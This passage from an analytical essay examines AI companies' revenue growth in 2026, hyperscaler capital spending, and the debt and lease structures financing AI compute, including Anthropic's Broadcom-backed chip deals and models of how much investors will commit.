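| September 30 | $71 billion | 4.5% |
| October 31 | $81 billion | 14% |

Revenue grew by an average of 33% a month in the seven months to the end of July and 8% a month in the next three. Even the slower rate would multiply revenue by about 2.4 in a year.

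The quarterly accounts also show the slowdown. Nolan reports that revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Press reports before the amended filing gave slightly different figures. *Anthropic's growth just flattened (really)* (Blodget, 2026) used $4.8 billion for the first quarter and $16.8 billion for the third. The filing puts the third quarter at $16.956 billion. EconoTimes gives the filing's total for the first nine months as $33.2 billion, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first quarter, in line with the $4.73 billion in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. Where the figures differ, the filing is the better source because Anthropic is legally responsible for its accuracy.

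Blodget noticed that a run-rate of $65 billion in July meant revenue of about $5.4 billion that month. If revenue for the whole quarter was $16.8 billion, August and September can't have been much better than July. Steady growth of 3.4% a month would produce that total. The filing's higher figure implies growth of 4.3% a month, close to the 4.5% in the table.

Blodget offered several explanations. August is often a slow month, and Anthropic may have lacked the computers to serve more customers. More worryingly for investors, demand might be growing more slowly, or customers might be moving some of their work to cheaper Chinese models, an explanation he thought usage data supported.

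Mowshowitz blamed the slowdown on Anthropic's products. He said that customers disliked several of its models, that some worried about how another retained their data, and that OpenAI's new model Astra was impressive. He expected growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter. October's growth of 14% fits his account better than Blodget's. So does OpenAI's growth of almost 50% in the third quarter, which suggests that some customers switched suppliers and kept spending. But one month of data is weak evidence for either view.

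Price cuts probably explain little of the slowdown. According to a summary of *The State of the AI Economy*, 2026 research by the newsletter Exponential View, each 10% drop in the price of tokens increases usage by 12–18%. Revenue then rises by 1–6%, though the seller has to pay for the extra computing.

Observers have mistaken temporary slowdowns in revenue growth for lasting ones before. In early 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's growth might have started to slow, because its revenue had been growing sevenfold a year since July 2025 instead of tenfold. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in a single quarter. In the spring, Semafor reported that OpenAI's revenue run-rate of around $25 billion implied growth of only 19% in 2026, but by September the run-rate had doubled.

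OpenAI has a longer revenue record than Anthropic, and its growth has been steadier. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue run-rate grew from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025, a factor of 3.2 per year. It then roughly tripled by August 2026.

Adding the two companies' quarterly revenue removes the effect of customers switching between them. The total rose from about $10.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $18.3 billion in the second and $27.0 billion in the third, growing 75% and then 48%. The growth rate, measured in doublings per quarter, fell by about 30% while revenue rose by only about 60%, so growth slowed faster than Erdil's rule predicts. Two quarters of growth are too few to establish a trend, especially since the first was so unusual, but this is the best evidence in the record for the skeptics' view.

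Anthropic warns in its filing that growth in its run-rate will slow, possibly sharply, but doesn't say when. A company about to sell shares has legal reasons to include such a warning, but this one is hard to dispute. If growth continued at October's pace, Anthropic's run-rate would pass $1 trillion in the summer of 2028 and exceed today's world output in 2031.

### Counting the same dollar twice

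Suppose a law firm pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud. Anthropic records $100 of revenue. It pays Amazon $20 for handling the sale and $50 for computing, and Amazon spends $30 on Nvidia chips. Anthropic, Amazon and Nvidia together record $200 of revenue, but only $100 comes from a customer outside the industry.

Analysts have to remove these overlaps to measure how much customers pay for AI. Exponential View did so and estimated that the whole generative AI industry had a revenue run-rate of about $175 billion in June 2026 (cited in You and Bye). Anthropic and OpenAI made up roughly half of this.

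The summary of *The State of the AI Economy* gives revenue of $110 billion for 2025 and $175 billion for 2026, and growth of about 35% a quarter. These can't all be right if the first two are full-year totals, because revenue growing 35% a quarter would more than triple in a year. The numbers are much more consistent if $110 billion was the run-rate around the start of 2026.

The Decoder reports that 34 AI startups were earning close to $80 billion a year, 89% of it at Anthropic and OpenAI. The total is somewhat inflated because it includes revenue that Anthropic shares with Amazon and Google and the 20% of revenue that OpenAI owes Microsoft. It also counts some revenue twice, because many smaller startups buy models from the two leaders and resell them inside their own products. This overlap can't change the total much, since the other 32 companies earn only about $9 billion between them.

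Cloud revenue is harder to interpret. When Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic spends the money on Amazon's computers, Amazon's cloud sales rise without any customer paying for AI. Ehsan notes that cloud revenue grew 39% at Amazon and 103% at Google in the third quarter, but that Amazon doesn't disclose how much of its cloud revenue comes from Anthropic. Anthropic's own revenue doesn't include its investors' money, though it does include venture capital that startups spend on Claude.

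Double counting that stays at a constant share of revenue doesn't change the growth rate, but it does affect extrapolations, because they depend on the starting level. If an analyst overstates revenue by a factor of two, the industry has eight doublings left instead of seven. The extra doubling adds one year to the forecast with constant growth and twelve years with a 30% slowdown.

Nvidia's revenue, Erdil's favorite measure, has a different problem because it reflects what companies expect from AI as much as what AI has earned. Chip buyers pay before earning the money back, so Nvidia's sales can grow faster than what customers pay for AI if buyers are optimistic, and can fall while customers' spending is still growing.

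### Scoring earlier forecasts

*AI in 2030* projected that revenue would triple each year, which was too low, and its chapter on investment gave a rate of only two to three times a year. From $6.5 billion at the beginning of 2025, growth of two to three times a year implies combined revenue of $20–40 billion in August 2026, but actual revenue was at least two and a half times as high. The projection of hundreds of billions of dollars before 2030 now looks cautious.

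In May 2025, FutureSearch (2025) forecast that OpenAI would have a revenue run-rate of $39 billion by mid-2027, with an 80% chance that it would be between $11 billion and $70 billion. OpenAI passed $40 billion by August 2026, nearly a year early. If its run-rate grows another 40% from its September level by mid-2027, it will reach the top of that range.

The companies also underestimated their own revenue growth. OpenAI and Anthropic projected $85 billion in combined revenue by 2027, which The Information called optimistic. They took in about $56 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and will pass $85 billion that year if fourth-quarter revenue is at least 9% higher than third-quarter revenue. Anthropic also told investors to expect a run-rate above $50 billion by the end of July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It reached $65 billion.

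Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was too optimistic about AI revenue growth. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he noted that OpenAI's revenue run-rate had recently doubled in six months, from $1 billion to $2 billion. At that pace, he calculated, it would reach about $10 billion by early 2025, and a large technology company might earn $100 billion a year from AI by the middle of 2026, fifty times OpenAI's $2 billion. OpenAI's run-rate was roughly $8 billion in March 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI, with a run-rate of $65 billion. If Anthropic's run-rate keeps growing at its average pace since July, it will pass $100 billion around the end of January 2027, about seven months later than Aschenbrenner projected.

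*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI rapidly automating its own development. FutureSearch's *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* calculated that OpenAI would need a revenue run-rate of $100 billion by mid-2027 to match the scenario, with two-thirds of it coming from agents. OpenAI had reached half that run-rate in September 2026. Doubling it in the remaining nine months or so would require slower growth than OpenAI has had over the past three years. Anthropic may reach $100 billion first, largely because of coding agents, so the scenario was right about the kind of product that would bring in the money. Its much more dramatic claims about what AI will do by mid-2027 need separate evidence.

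People who extended the fastest recent trend made better forecasts than those who expected growth to slow, at least over two years. OpenAI nevertheless expects its growth to slow considerably. *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports the company's projection from February. OpenAI is on course for around $35 billion in 2026, so reaching $280 billion would take three doublings in four years. Starting from its recent pace of tripling each year, this implies that its growth rate falls by about 46% with each doubling of revenue, close to the worst case for software companies. The forecast may be too low, as earlier ones were, but OpenAI also had a reason to forecast high revenue because it was seeking money from the people it gave the forecast to.

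### Whether the exceptional year will repeat

You and Bye describe two possible explanations for the revenue growth of 2026. AI may be on its way to automating much of the economy, in which case there is no reason to expect its revenue to grow like that of ordinary software. Alternatively, coding agents may have become good enough around the end of 2025 that many customers bought them at once, in which case growth will slow when most of those customers have them.

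ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's revenue from $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023. Growth slowed in 2024, but revenue still tripled. A forecast that extended the 2023 growth rate would have been far too high.

A series of jumps like these can look like steady exponential growth over a long period. The growth continues as long as AI keeps gaining abilities that open new markets, each about as large relative to existing revenue as the last one was. After coding, the next markets could be large projects that agents complete on their own and office work outside software, both much bigger than the market for programming tools. If AI can't do that work reliably, the size of the coding market will limit revenue.

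Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about twelvefold in a year, while customers who were already paying a year earlier increased their spending about ninefold. If the second figure covers all of Anthropic's business, those customers account for roughly three-quarters of current revenue, so most of the growth came from them rather than from companies new to Claude. They spent more either because the models became able to do much more for them or because firms that had tried Claude with a few employees gave it to everyone. Growth from giving more employees access ends once they all have it.

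The exceptional pace can't continue through the 2030s. If revenue keeps tripling, AI will be as large as today's world economy in about six years, according to a calculation by You and Bye, who don't offer it as a forecast. Either growth slows within those six years, or AI transforms the economy so much that comparisons with the internet and software stop being useful.

Repeating Erdil's exercise with newer figures shortens the first doubling from a year to seven months, assuming growth of 35% a quarter. The starting point is the industry's June 2026 run-rate of $175 billion, which is again about seven doublings short of $20 trillion.

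| Fall in growth rate per doubling | Revenue in mid-2028 | Revenue in mid-2031 | Revenue in mid-2036 | Yearly growth by mid-2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.1 trillion | $75 trillion | more than the world economy | over 200% |
| 30% | $1.0 trillion | $3.5 trillion | $11 trillion | 22% |
| 50% | $0.8 trillion | $1.6 trillion | $3.1 trillion | 8% |

With a 30% slowdown, revenue reaches $20 trillion in 2040. The same rule gave a date of about 2051 when applied to Nvidia in early 2025, assuming the first doubling took one year. The two calculations use different measures of revenue, but most of the difference comes from faster initial growth in the newer one. Someone who still believes in the 30% rule should therefore expect revenue to reach $20 trillion about a decade earlier than they did in early 2025.

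The industry would need roughly $2.0 trillion in revenue to break even on Lee and Greenbaum's projected spending for 2031, and $2.7 trillion to self-finance it. Revenue of $3.5 trillion would be enough for both, but $1.6 trillion would fall short of even the break-even figure. Growth averaging about 60% a year from mid-2026 would be enough to break even, so the industry doesn't need to repeat 2026's growth to justify the data centers it plans to build by 2031.

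Continued scaling through the 2030s requires much more. On the 30% path, AI revenue reaches $11 trillion a year by mid-2036 but is by then growing only 22% a year. If spending on compute grows at the same rate and price-performance improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, companies can buy about 1.7 times as much compute each year as the year before. By Nesov's figures, the cost of a leading training system alone rose by a factor of about 2.35 a year between 2024 and 2026. AI could therefore become one of the largest industries in history and still be unable to pay for scaling at the pace of the 2020s.

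## Where outside capital comes from and what it costs

A company that wants to build faster than its AI revenue allows needs other funding. The hyperscalers paid for data centers with profits from their older businesses in search advertising, online shopping and office software. They now spend nearly all the cash they bring in, so further growth increasingly depends on bonds, share sales and loans secured on chips or buildings.

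### How much cash the hyperscalers have left

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). That was 84% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's quarterly figure below comes from *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), and its January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate.

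| Company | Capex, third quarter of 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

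Microsoft's plan was $175 billion in July. The company lowered it because other firms were late delivering capacity, not because it lacked money.

The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend $1 trillion between them. That would be about 37% more than in 2026, compared with average growth of roughly 70% a year from 2024 to 2026.

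Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capex. For the four companies together, it was $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year earlier. The twelve-month total was still $151 billion in June, so most of the fall came in a single quarter. Another quarterly drop of that size would take it below zero. Amazon's twelve-month figure fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. In the third quarter, free cash flow was negative at every company except Microsoft. Alphabet's was minus $9.1 billion, though a European fine and a stock of chips for resale account for part of that.

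The hyperscalers are still very profitable, but their free cash flow is close to zero. Unless they raise outside capital, their capex can grow only as fast as their operating cash flow.

To get a sense of the amounts, start from JPMorgan's forecast of large technology companies' cash flow and capex in 2027, and suppose that afterward their operating cash flow grows 20% a year and their capex 40%:

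| Year | Operating cash flow | Capex | Money needed from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.90 trillion | $1.10 trillion | $0.20 trillion |
| 2028 | $1.08 trillion | $1.54 trillion | $0.46 trillion |
| 2029 | $1.30 trillion | $2.16 trillion | $0.86 trillion |
| 2030 | $1.56 trillion | $3.02 trillion | $1.46 trillion |

Over the four years, the companies would need about $3 trillion from lenders and shareholders, even if they paid no dividends. If capex also grew only 20% a year, they would need about $1.1 trillion. The growth rates are hypothetical, but the funding gap widens quickly whenever capex grows faster than the rest of the business.

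Growth in the older businesses might also slow. Chittum reports that Google's search revenue grew 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Some investors worry that people are asking chatbots instead. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after those results, even though its cloud revenue had more than doubled. If AI reduces search revenue, Alphabet will lose some of the profit that pays for its AI data centers, and that money will have to come from cloud customers instead.

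### Promises to spend $3 trillion

Capex includes only what the companies have already bought. On October 30, 2026, Bloomberg calculated that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending. *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion* (Stanciuc, 2026) divides this into $1.3 trillion for leases that haven't started and $1.9 trillion for other orders, such as equipment and energy. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta for over $800 billion.

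Alphabet's own figures, which Fitzgerald quotes from its earnings call, agree with the tally. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of purchase commitments and $152 billion of future leases and other obligations.

The $3 trillion total is rough. It includes some leases that last 30 years and some spending on things like Meta's consumer gadgets or the rights to show films and sport. It leaves out existing debts and leases already under way, according to ifeng's report on the same tally. The companies also define their commitments differently. Adding the total to capex forecasts would count some spending twice, because an order for chips becomes capex when the chips arrive.

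The clearest growth is in leases that haven't started. Reuters' *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (2026) put them at $1.09 trillion for the same five companies in early August. If Bloomberg counted them the same way three months earlier, they had grown by about a fifth.

A developer with a signed lease from a hyperscaler can use it to borrow enough to build the data center. The hyperscaler doesn't have to pay anything or record a debt until later, according to researchers quoted in Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026). Lenders agree to the developer's loan because of the hyperscaler's credit.

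According to ifeng's summary of a Wall Street Journal analysis, Meta agreed to rent the Hyperion data center in Louisiana for four years from 2029, with options to extend the lease to 20 years. Rent for the first four years comes to about $12.3 billion, which isn't enough to repay the project's $27.3 billion in financing. The lenders agreed to this because Meta also promised to cover bondholders' losses if it leaves before the 20 years are up. Meta hasn't recorded this promise as a liability because it considers a payment unlikely.

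The Journal analyzed nine companies, including the chipmakers Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD. It also arrived at about $3 trillion, roughly three times what those companies already owed in leases and long-term debt.

A columnist for Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that these contracts undermine the assumption that large technology companies can simply stop spending if demand for AI disappoints. The contracts make companies more likely to finish the data centers planned for the next few years, but could slow the growth of compute after that. If revenue falls short, companies will still owe the rent, and the easiest spending to cut will be whatever they haven't yet signed for, including the next, larger generation of computers.

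### Bonds and shares

A hyperscaler can also borrow in its own name. Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion during 2025, and investors have bought technology companies' bonds maturing in 30, 40 or even 100 years, Fortune (2026) reports. Amazon has raised about $10 billion in the largest Canadian-dollar bond sale ever.

About 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure goes to servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years. Buyers of its 100-year bonds are therefore relying on Alphabet's whole business, including whatever it sells decades from now. This is why hyperscalers can borrow easily even if a particular data center turns out badly, and why a young AI developer can't borrow on the same terms.

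In March 2026 Alphabet had plenty of room to take on more obligations. It held $126.8 billion in cash, and Fortune calculated that its obligations, including leases that hadn't started, were only 3.4% of its market value. Fortune's figure left out most of Alphabet's orders for equipment and energy. By September its commitments, including purchases, totaled $1.08 trillion, about a third of its market value after its shares fell in October. Alphabet will get chips and electricity for this money, so the commitments aren't the same as debt, but it still has to fund them.

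Companies that raise money by selling shares don't have to repay it. Alphabet set out to raise $85 billion this way in 2026, and Anthropic raised $65 billion from private investors in May at a valuation of $965 billion. Those investors got roughly 7% of the company. At half that valuation, raising the same sum would have meant giving up about 13%.

Selling shares is cheapest when investors are most enthusiastic. After a 13% fall in its share price, a company has to issue 15% more shares to raise the same amount. The cost of debt, by contrast, is fixed when the company borrows, but the payments fall due however badly the business does.

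### How Anthropic got chips for $34.5 billion

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that it would invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, although its annualized revenue was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the money to nearly $50 billion of debt, much of which lenders agreed to before Anthropic's revenue began rising sharply in 2026.

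About $34.5 billion of this is for chips. Anthropic wanted more than a gigawatt of TPUs, the AI chips Google makes with the chip company Broadcom. The investment firm Apollo and its partners set up a special purpose vehicle, a company that exists only for this transaction. It borrows the $34.5 billion, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the loans, and if the rent stops, the lenders have a claim on the racks.

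The lenders provide the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. The total lent should never be much more than the value of the racks already delivered.

The vehicle must repay senior debt before junior debt, so senior lenders take less risk and accept lower interest rates. Atlas SP Partners, an Apollo company, also put in $0.8 billion as the vehicle's owner, according to 董's article *标杆“芯片融资”交易* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

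| Source of money | Amount | Yearly interest | Support from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior debt, A1 | $6.0 billion | 1 percentage point above US government debt | Yes |
| Senior debt, A2 | $24.0 billion | 5.75% | Yes |
| Junior debt, B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No |
| Owner's stake | $0.8 billion | None; the owner keeps what is left | No |

Banks bought the A1 debt. Much of the A2 debt went to investors such as Athene, Apollo's insurance company, which needs steady income for many years to pay its policyholders.

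Broadcom has promised to cover the senior lenders' losses, up to a reported maximum of $29 billion, if Anthropic defaults and selling the racks doesn't raise enough to repay them. Broadcom lends no money itself, and it provides this backstop because it profits from selling the chips.

The junior lenders receive 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. As Epoch AI points out, this gap overstates the backstop's value, because the junior lenders are also repaid after the others.

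For a loan *D* at interest rate *i*, repaid in five equal yearly payments, each payment is

*D* × *i* / (1 − (1 + *i*)^−5)

If A1 costs about the same as A2, the average interest rate is 6.1%, and Anthropic's rent has to cover about $8.2 billion a year. If the rate were 8.5% on the whole amount, the rent would have to cover $8.8 billion, only 7% more. Anthropic could easily have afforded the difference, so Broadcom's backstop matters mainly because cautious lenders such as insurers might not have lent $30 billion without it at any reasonable rate.

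### Who loses if Anthropic stops paying

If Anthropic stops paying rent, Broadcom can take over the lease and pay the rent itself, or arrange a sale of the racks. The money from a sale goes first to the senior lenders until they are repaid in full, then to the junior lenders, and then to Atlas SP Partners.

The losses therefore fall in the reverse order. Take the worst moment for a default, with all $34.5 billion lent and none of it repaid:

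| Racks sell for | Owner loses | Junior lenders lose | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $33 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $30 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | nothing | nothing |
| $20 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $10 billion | nothing |
| $10 billion | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $20 billion | nothing |
| $0 | $0.8 billion | $4.5 billion | $29 billion | $1 billion |

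In practice, the vehicle will owe less each year as Anthropic pays its rent, but the racks will also be worth less. If the racks lose value as fast as the chips in Zeoli's calculation, which fall to 71% of their original price after one year and 51% after two, racks that cost $35.3 billion would be worth $18 billion after two years. After two years of equal payments, the vehicle would still owe $22 billion. If senior and junior debt had shrunk in proportion, $19 billion of that would be owed to the senior lenders and $2.9 billion to the junior lenders. Selling the racks would leave the senior lenders $1 billion short, which Broadcom would pay, and the junior lenders would lose all they were still owed.

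That is a small loss for Broadcom. But Anthropic is most likely to stop paying if demand for AI has collapsed, in which case many other companies will be selling chips too. If that halves the price of the racks to $9 billion, Broadcom has to pay $10 billion.

### Five data centers

The TPUs need somewhere to go. A company called Fluidstack will rent space for them in five data centers, and Anthropic will rent it from Fluidstack. The companies building the data centers have borrowed $15.2 billion:

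| Data center | Developer | Capacity for computers | Debt | Debt per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Mariner | TeraWulf | 378 MW | $3.2 billion | $8.5 million |
| Barber Lake | Cipher | 207 MW | $1.7 billion | $8.4 million |
| Abernathy | Fluidstack joint venture | 168 MW | $1.3 billion | $7.7 million |
| River Bend | Hut 8 | 245 MW | $3.25 billion | $13.3 million |
| Meridian Arc | Next Frontier and Fluidstack | 430 MW | $5.7 billion | $13.3 million |

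If Anthropic stops paying Fluidstack, Fluidstack still owes its own rent, and if it can't pay, Google covers part of the lenders' losses. The terms vary, but at Lake Mariner Google can either pay the missing rent and take over the lease or make a single payment toward the debt. In return, Google received the right to acquire shares in TeraWulf. If Google's payment isn't enough, the lenders can claim the building, which may be easier to rent out again than a five-year-old chip is to sell.

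Google's promise takes effect only once a lease begins. Until then, lenders depend on TeraWulf's commitment to finish the buildings. They receive 7.75% interest at Lake Mariner, two percentage points more than the A2 lenders get for financing chips. Epoch AI suspects the difference reflects possible construction delays and the limits on Google's support.

### Is financing an immediate limit?

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. Lenders supplied nearly six times Anthropic's annual revenue at the time of its announcement, and they should be willing to lend much more as the company grows.

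A bigger deal followed within months, in October 2026, when three banks and Blackstone, another investment firm, agreed to provide $63 billion for more Broadcom equipment that Anthropic will lease (Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026)). Broadcom's support covers an amount equal to the senior debt, which is about $43.5 billion according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. That leaves nearly $20 billion, or 31% of the total, unsupported, compared with $4.5 billion of debt, or 13%, in the earlier deal.

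Including the first round for chips and data centers, lenders had by then agreed to provide about $113 billion for one developer's computers, or four-fifths of Nesov's $140 billion ceiling for a training system. Some of these computers will serve customers, and they won't all be in one place, but it would now be hard to argue that nobody will finance a system of that size. Epoch AI's conclusion looks right for the next couple of years.

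The $34.5 billion deal is weaker evidence of what lenders think of Anthropic. 张, in *以担保换订单！博通敲定Anthropic 350亿美元芯片大单，“AI闭环”越滚越多？*, cites a Financial Times report that some investors who bid in the first deal couldn't see Anthropic's accounts beforehand. They could still lend with some confidence because they knew Broadcom would cover their losses. Most of the $34.5 billion therefore reflects lenders' confidence in Broadcom. The $4.5 billion of junior debt and the larger unsupported part of the October deal are better evidence of confidence in Anthropic and its chips.

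### Why it might not work for trillions

Backstops shift much of the risk that Anthropic will fail to pay onto Broadcom and Google, which also depend on demand for AI computing, so skeptics can still expect the money to run out. If AI companies stopped buying chips, Broadcom would lose sales and have to pay Anthropic's lenders in the same year. Google would lose an important customer for its chips and cloud and have to pay Fluidstack's rent, and its stake of about 14% in Anthropic would lose value. It would still owe the money it has promised for its own data centers.

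Suppose Anthropic, Broadcom and Google each had a 5% chance of defaulting in a given year. If those chances were unrelated, all three would default together about once in 8,000 years. If one slump could cause all three to default, joint defaults might be nearly as frequent as slumps. The actual chance of default is far below 5% for Broadcom and Google, but the same reasoning applies. A lender who treats a backstop as independent protection will charge too little interest.

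The other difficulty is Broadcom's size. In early May 2026 it had $65 billion of debt and $19.6 billion in cash. Its backstops for the two Anthropic deals could total about $72 billion, more than its debt. The actual exposure should stay lower, since lenders provide the money in stages and Anthropic repays it along the way. 황 (2026), in *브로드컴, 앤트로픽 AI칩 구매에 630억달러 조달 지원*, notes that the companies haven't published the terms on which Broadcom would pay in the October deal.

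Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to finance more than 20 gigawatts for AI developers by the end of 2028. 张 reports that this could mean $700 billion of chip purchases. If Broadcom backed 69% of that, as in the October deal, its commitments would total $480 billion. At the higher share in the first deal, they would total nearly $600 billion. Lenders would presumably start asking whether Broadcom could meet its commitments long before they grew that large.

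S&P said the first deal would be mildly negative for Broadcom's credit. Moody's considers Broadcom one of the strongest large technology companies, but warned that several such deals in a short time would increase the risk. Broadcom announced the second deal less than five months after the first.

Lenders could get around the limits of Broadcom's balance sheet by lending without a supplier's guarantee. In August 2026 Nvidia announced a plan with six financial firms to raise more than $500 billion of outside money for AI computers over the long term. As Huang describes it, the firms would judge for themselves what the equipment is worth, and Nvidia wouldn't take on the risk that it loses value. If the plan works at close to its intended scale, Broadcom's limits will matter much less. So far, documented lending without a supplier's guarantee totals tens of billions of dollars, while continued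 scaling in the 2030s would require trillions.

Lenders' capacity is also limited. Morgan Stanley expects American AI companies and their partners to raise more than $1 trillion from capital markets by 2028. According to 张, banks are already finding it hard to absorb so much AI debt, which is one reason private investment firms and insurers now supply a large part of it. Each will want to avoid having too much money in one industry, even at good interest rates.

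### What higher interest rates would do

Higher interest rates would raise the cost of new loans, but the effect depends on how long the borrower takes to repay. Chip loans last only a few years, so most of each payment goes toward principal. The table compares a $10 billion loan for chips with one for data centers, using the rates above and assuming the data center loan is repaid over 20 years.

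| Loan of $10 billion | Yearly payment | Payment if rates are 3 points higher | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 5 years at 6.1% | $2.4 billion | $2.6 billion | 8% |
| Data centers, 20 years at 7.75% | $1.0 billion | $1.2 billion | 24% |

An 8% increase in rent would matter little to an AI developer whose revenue is doubling. Across the industry, though, a cost of capital of 13% instead of 10% would raise the revenue AI companies need to break even in 2031 from $2.0 trillion to $2.2 trillion. The extra $200 billion is nearly twice what OpenAI and Anthropic currently earn in a year.

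Fixed rates protect a borrower only on loans it already has, which helps less in an industry growing this fast. If AI debt doubles every year, at least half of it is always less than a year old, so a rise in interest rates would soon affect most of the industry's debt.

If investors required higher returns, share prices would probably fall more than the value of loans. Much of an AI developer's value lies in profits expected many years from now. To an investor who requires a 10% return, $100 of profit in ten years is worth $39 today. At 13%, it is worth $29. A developer whose share price fell by a quarter would have to sell a third more shares to raise the same amount, even if its customers were spending as much as before.

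### When borrowing stops growing

Leasing makes rapid growth look cheap because most of the payments come later. Under the terms of the first TPU deal, a developer pays about $24 a year for five years for each $100 of chips. If the value of the chips it newly leases doubles every year, most of its chips are new and most of the payments are still to come. In a year when it adds $100 of chips, it owes only $46 in rent on all its chips.

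| Yearly growth in new leases | Total rent due in a year when the developer adds $100 of chips |
|---|---|
| 100% | $46 |
| 50% | $62 |
| 20% | $85 |
| None | $119 |

Suppose that after years of doubling its purchases, the developer reaches its investment ceiling and adds $100 of chips every year from then on. Its rent still rises from $46 to $119 over the next four years, as bigger leases replace the small ones from the early years. The developer's revenue would have to grow about 27% a year over that period to keep rent from taking a larger share of it.

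## How investors commit money in stages and when they might stop

A developer whose rent keeps rising after it stops expanding needs investors who will wait for its revenue to catch up. How long they will wait depends on why they invested. If they invested mainly for what AI could eventually be worth, they can justify almost any sum. If they commit only somewhat more than current AI revenue justifies, spending can grow only in steps, and one bad year might stop it.

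### GATE and its all-knowing planner

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of the world economy in which AI gradually takes over people's work. Its baseline version has an imaginary planner instead of investors. The planner runs the whole economy and knows in advance how much compute it will take to automate any given share of tasks.

The planner divides the world's output between consumption, computers, research on chips, research on algorithms, and ordinary capital such as factories. The model's technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), has the planner choose the division that maximizes

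∫ *e*^(−(*β* − *n*)*t*) × (*c*^(1−*η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*) d*t*

Here *c* is consumption per person at time *t*, *β* is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and *n* is the growth rate of the labor force. A higher *η* means extra consumption loses value faster as people get richer. The planner moves money from consumption into computers until another dollar of computers would add no more to people's discounted future welfare than consuming that dollar would add to their welfare today.

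Two things hold the planner back. Computers depreciate by about 30% a year, and buying them quickly costs extra because chip production is slow to expand. If the planner expands the stock of computers at a yearly rate *x* before depreciation, it pays this multiple of the normal price:

((1 + *ax*)^*χ* − 1) / (*χax*)

The paper considers values of *χ* above 2. If *χ* = 3 and *a* = 1, values chosen only for illustration, expanding by 10% in a year costs 1.1 times the normal price, and doubling costs 2.3 times the normal price.

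Even so, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output into AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, before AI has produced much of value. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic. Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025) gives a similar figure of $25 trillion for 2025, or 24% of world output. The paper explains that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all of that work, spending $25 trillion to get there one year sooner might well be worth it.

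Doubt about whether AI will get that far explains only part of the gap between the planner and real investors. In one version, the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can never automate more than 30% of tasks, and also gets lower returns from research, to account for benefits that leak to competitors. Initial investment then falls from 24% of world output to about 15%. Companies spent around 0.4% on AI in 2025, so even this planner invests roughly forty times as much.

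Potlogea and Ho treat the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they can't say what mainly causes the gap. A more basic problem, according to the technical paper, is that *GATE* has no competing firms, prices or interest rates, so its planner never has to persuade anyone to lend it money.

### Edelman's rule of thumb

Yafah Edelman, Epoch AI's head of data and trends, says her biggest disagreement with GATE may be over its investment rule. In a podcast, she and Sevilla discuss a simpler alternative, in which investors can't tell whether the right amount to spend on AI is tens of billions of dollars or tens of trillions, so they look at current results and assume that growth will continue for another year or two. Edelman's rule of thumb is that yearly investment will be about ten times current AI revenue, and that each further tenfold build-out will take a year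 longer than the last. She calls the numbers very approximate.

Owning computers worth about ten times current annual revenue can be reasonable when revenue is growing quickly. Suppose revenue triples every year and new computers take eighteen months to start earning. For each dollar of revenue today, investors then expect 3^1.5, or about $5.20, when the computers are ready. If computers break even on 50 cents of annual revenue per dollar of their value, $5.20 of revenue is enough to justify owning $10.40 worth of them. This figure includes all the computers in use, not just one year's purchases, but most of them are new when the stock is growing this fast.

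The multiple depends heavily on expected growth:

| Expected growth in revenue per year | Computers justified per dollar of current revenue |
|---|---|
| 3 times | $10.40 |
| 1.6 times | $4.00 |
| 1.2 times | $2.60 |

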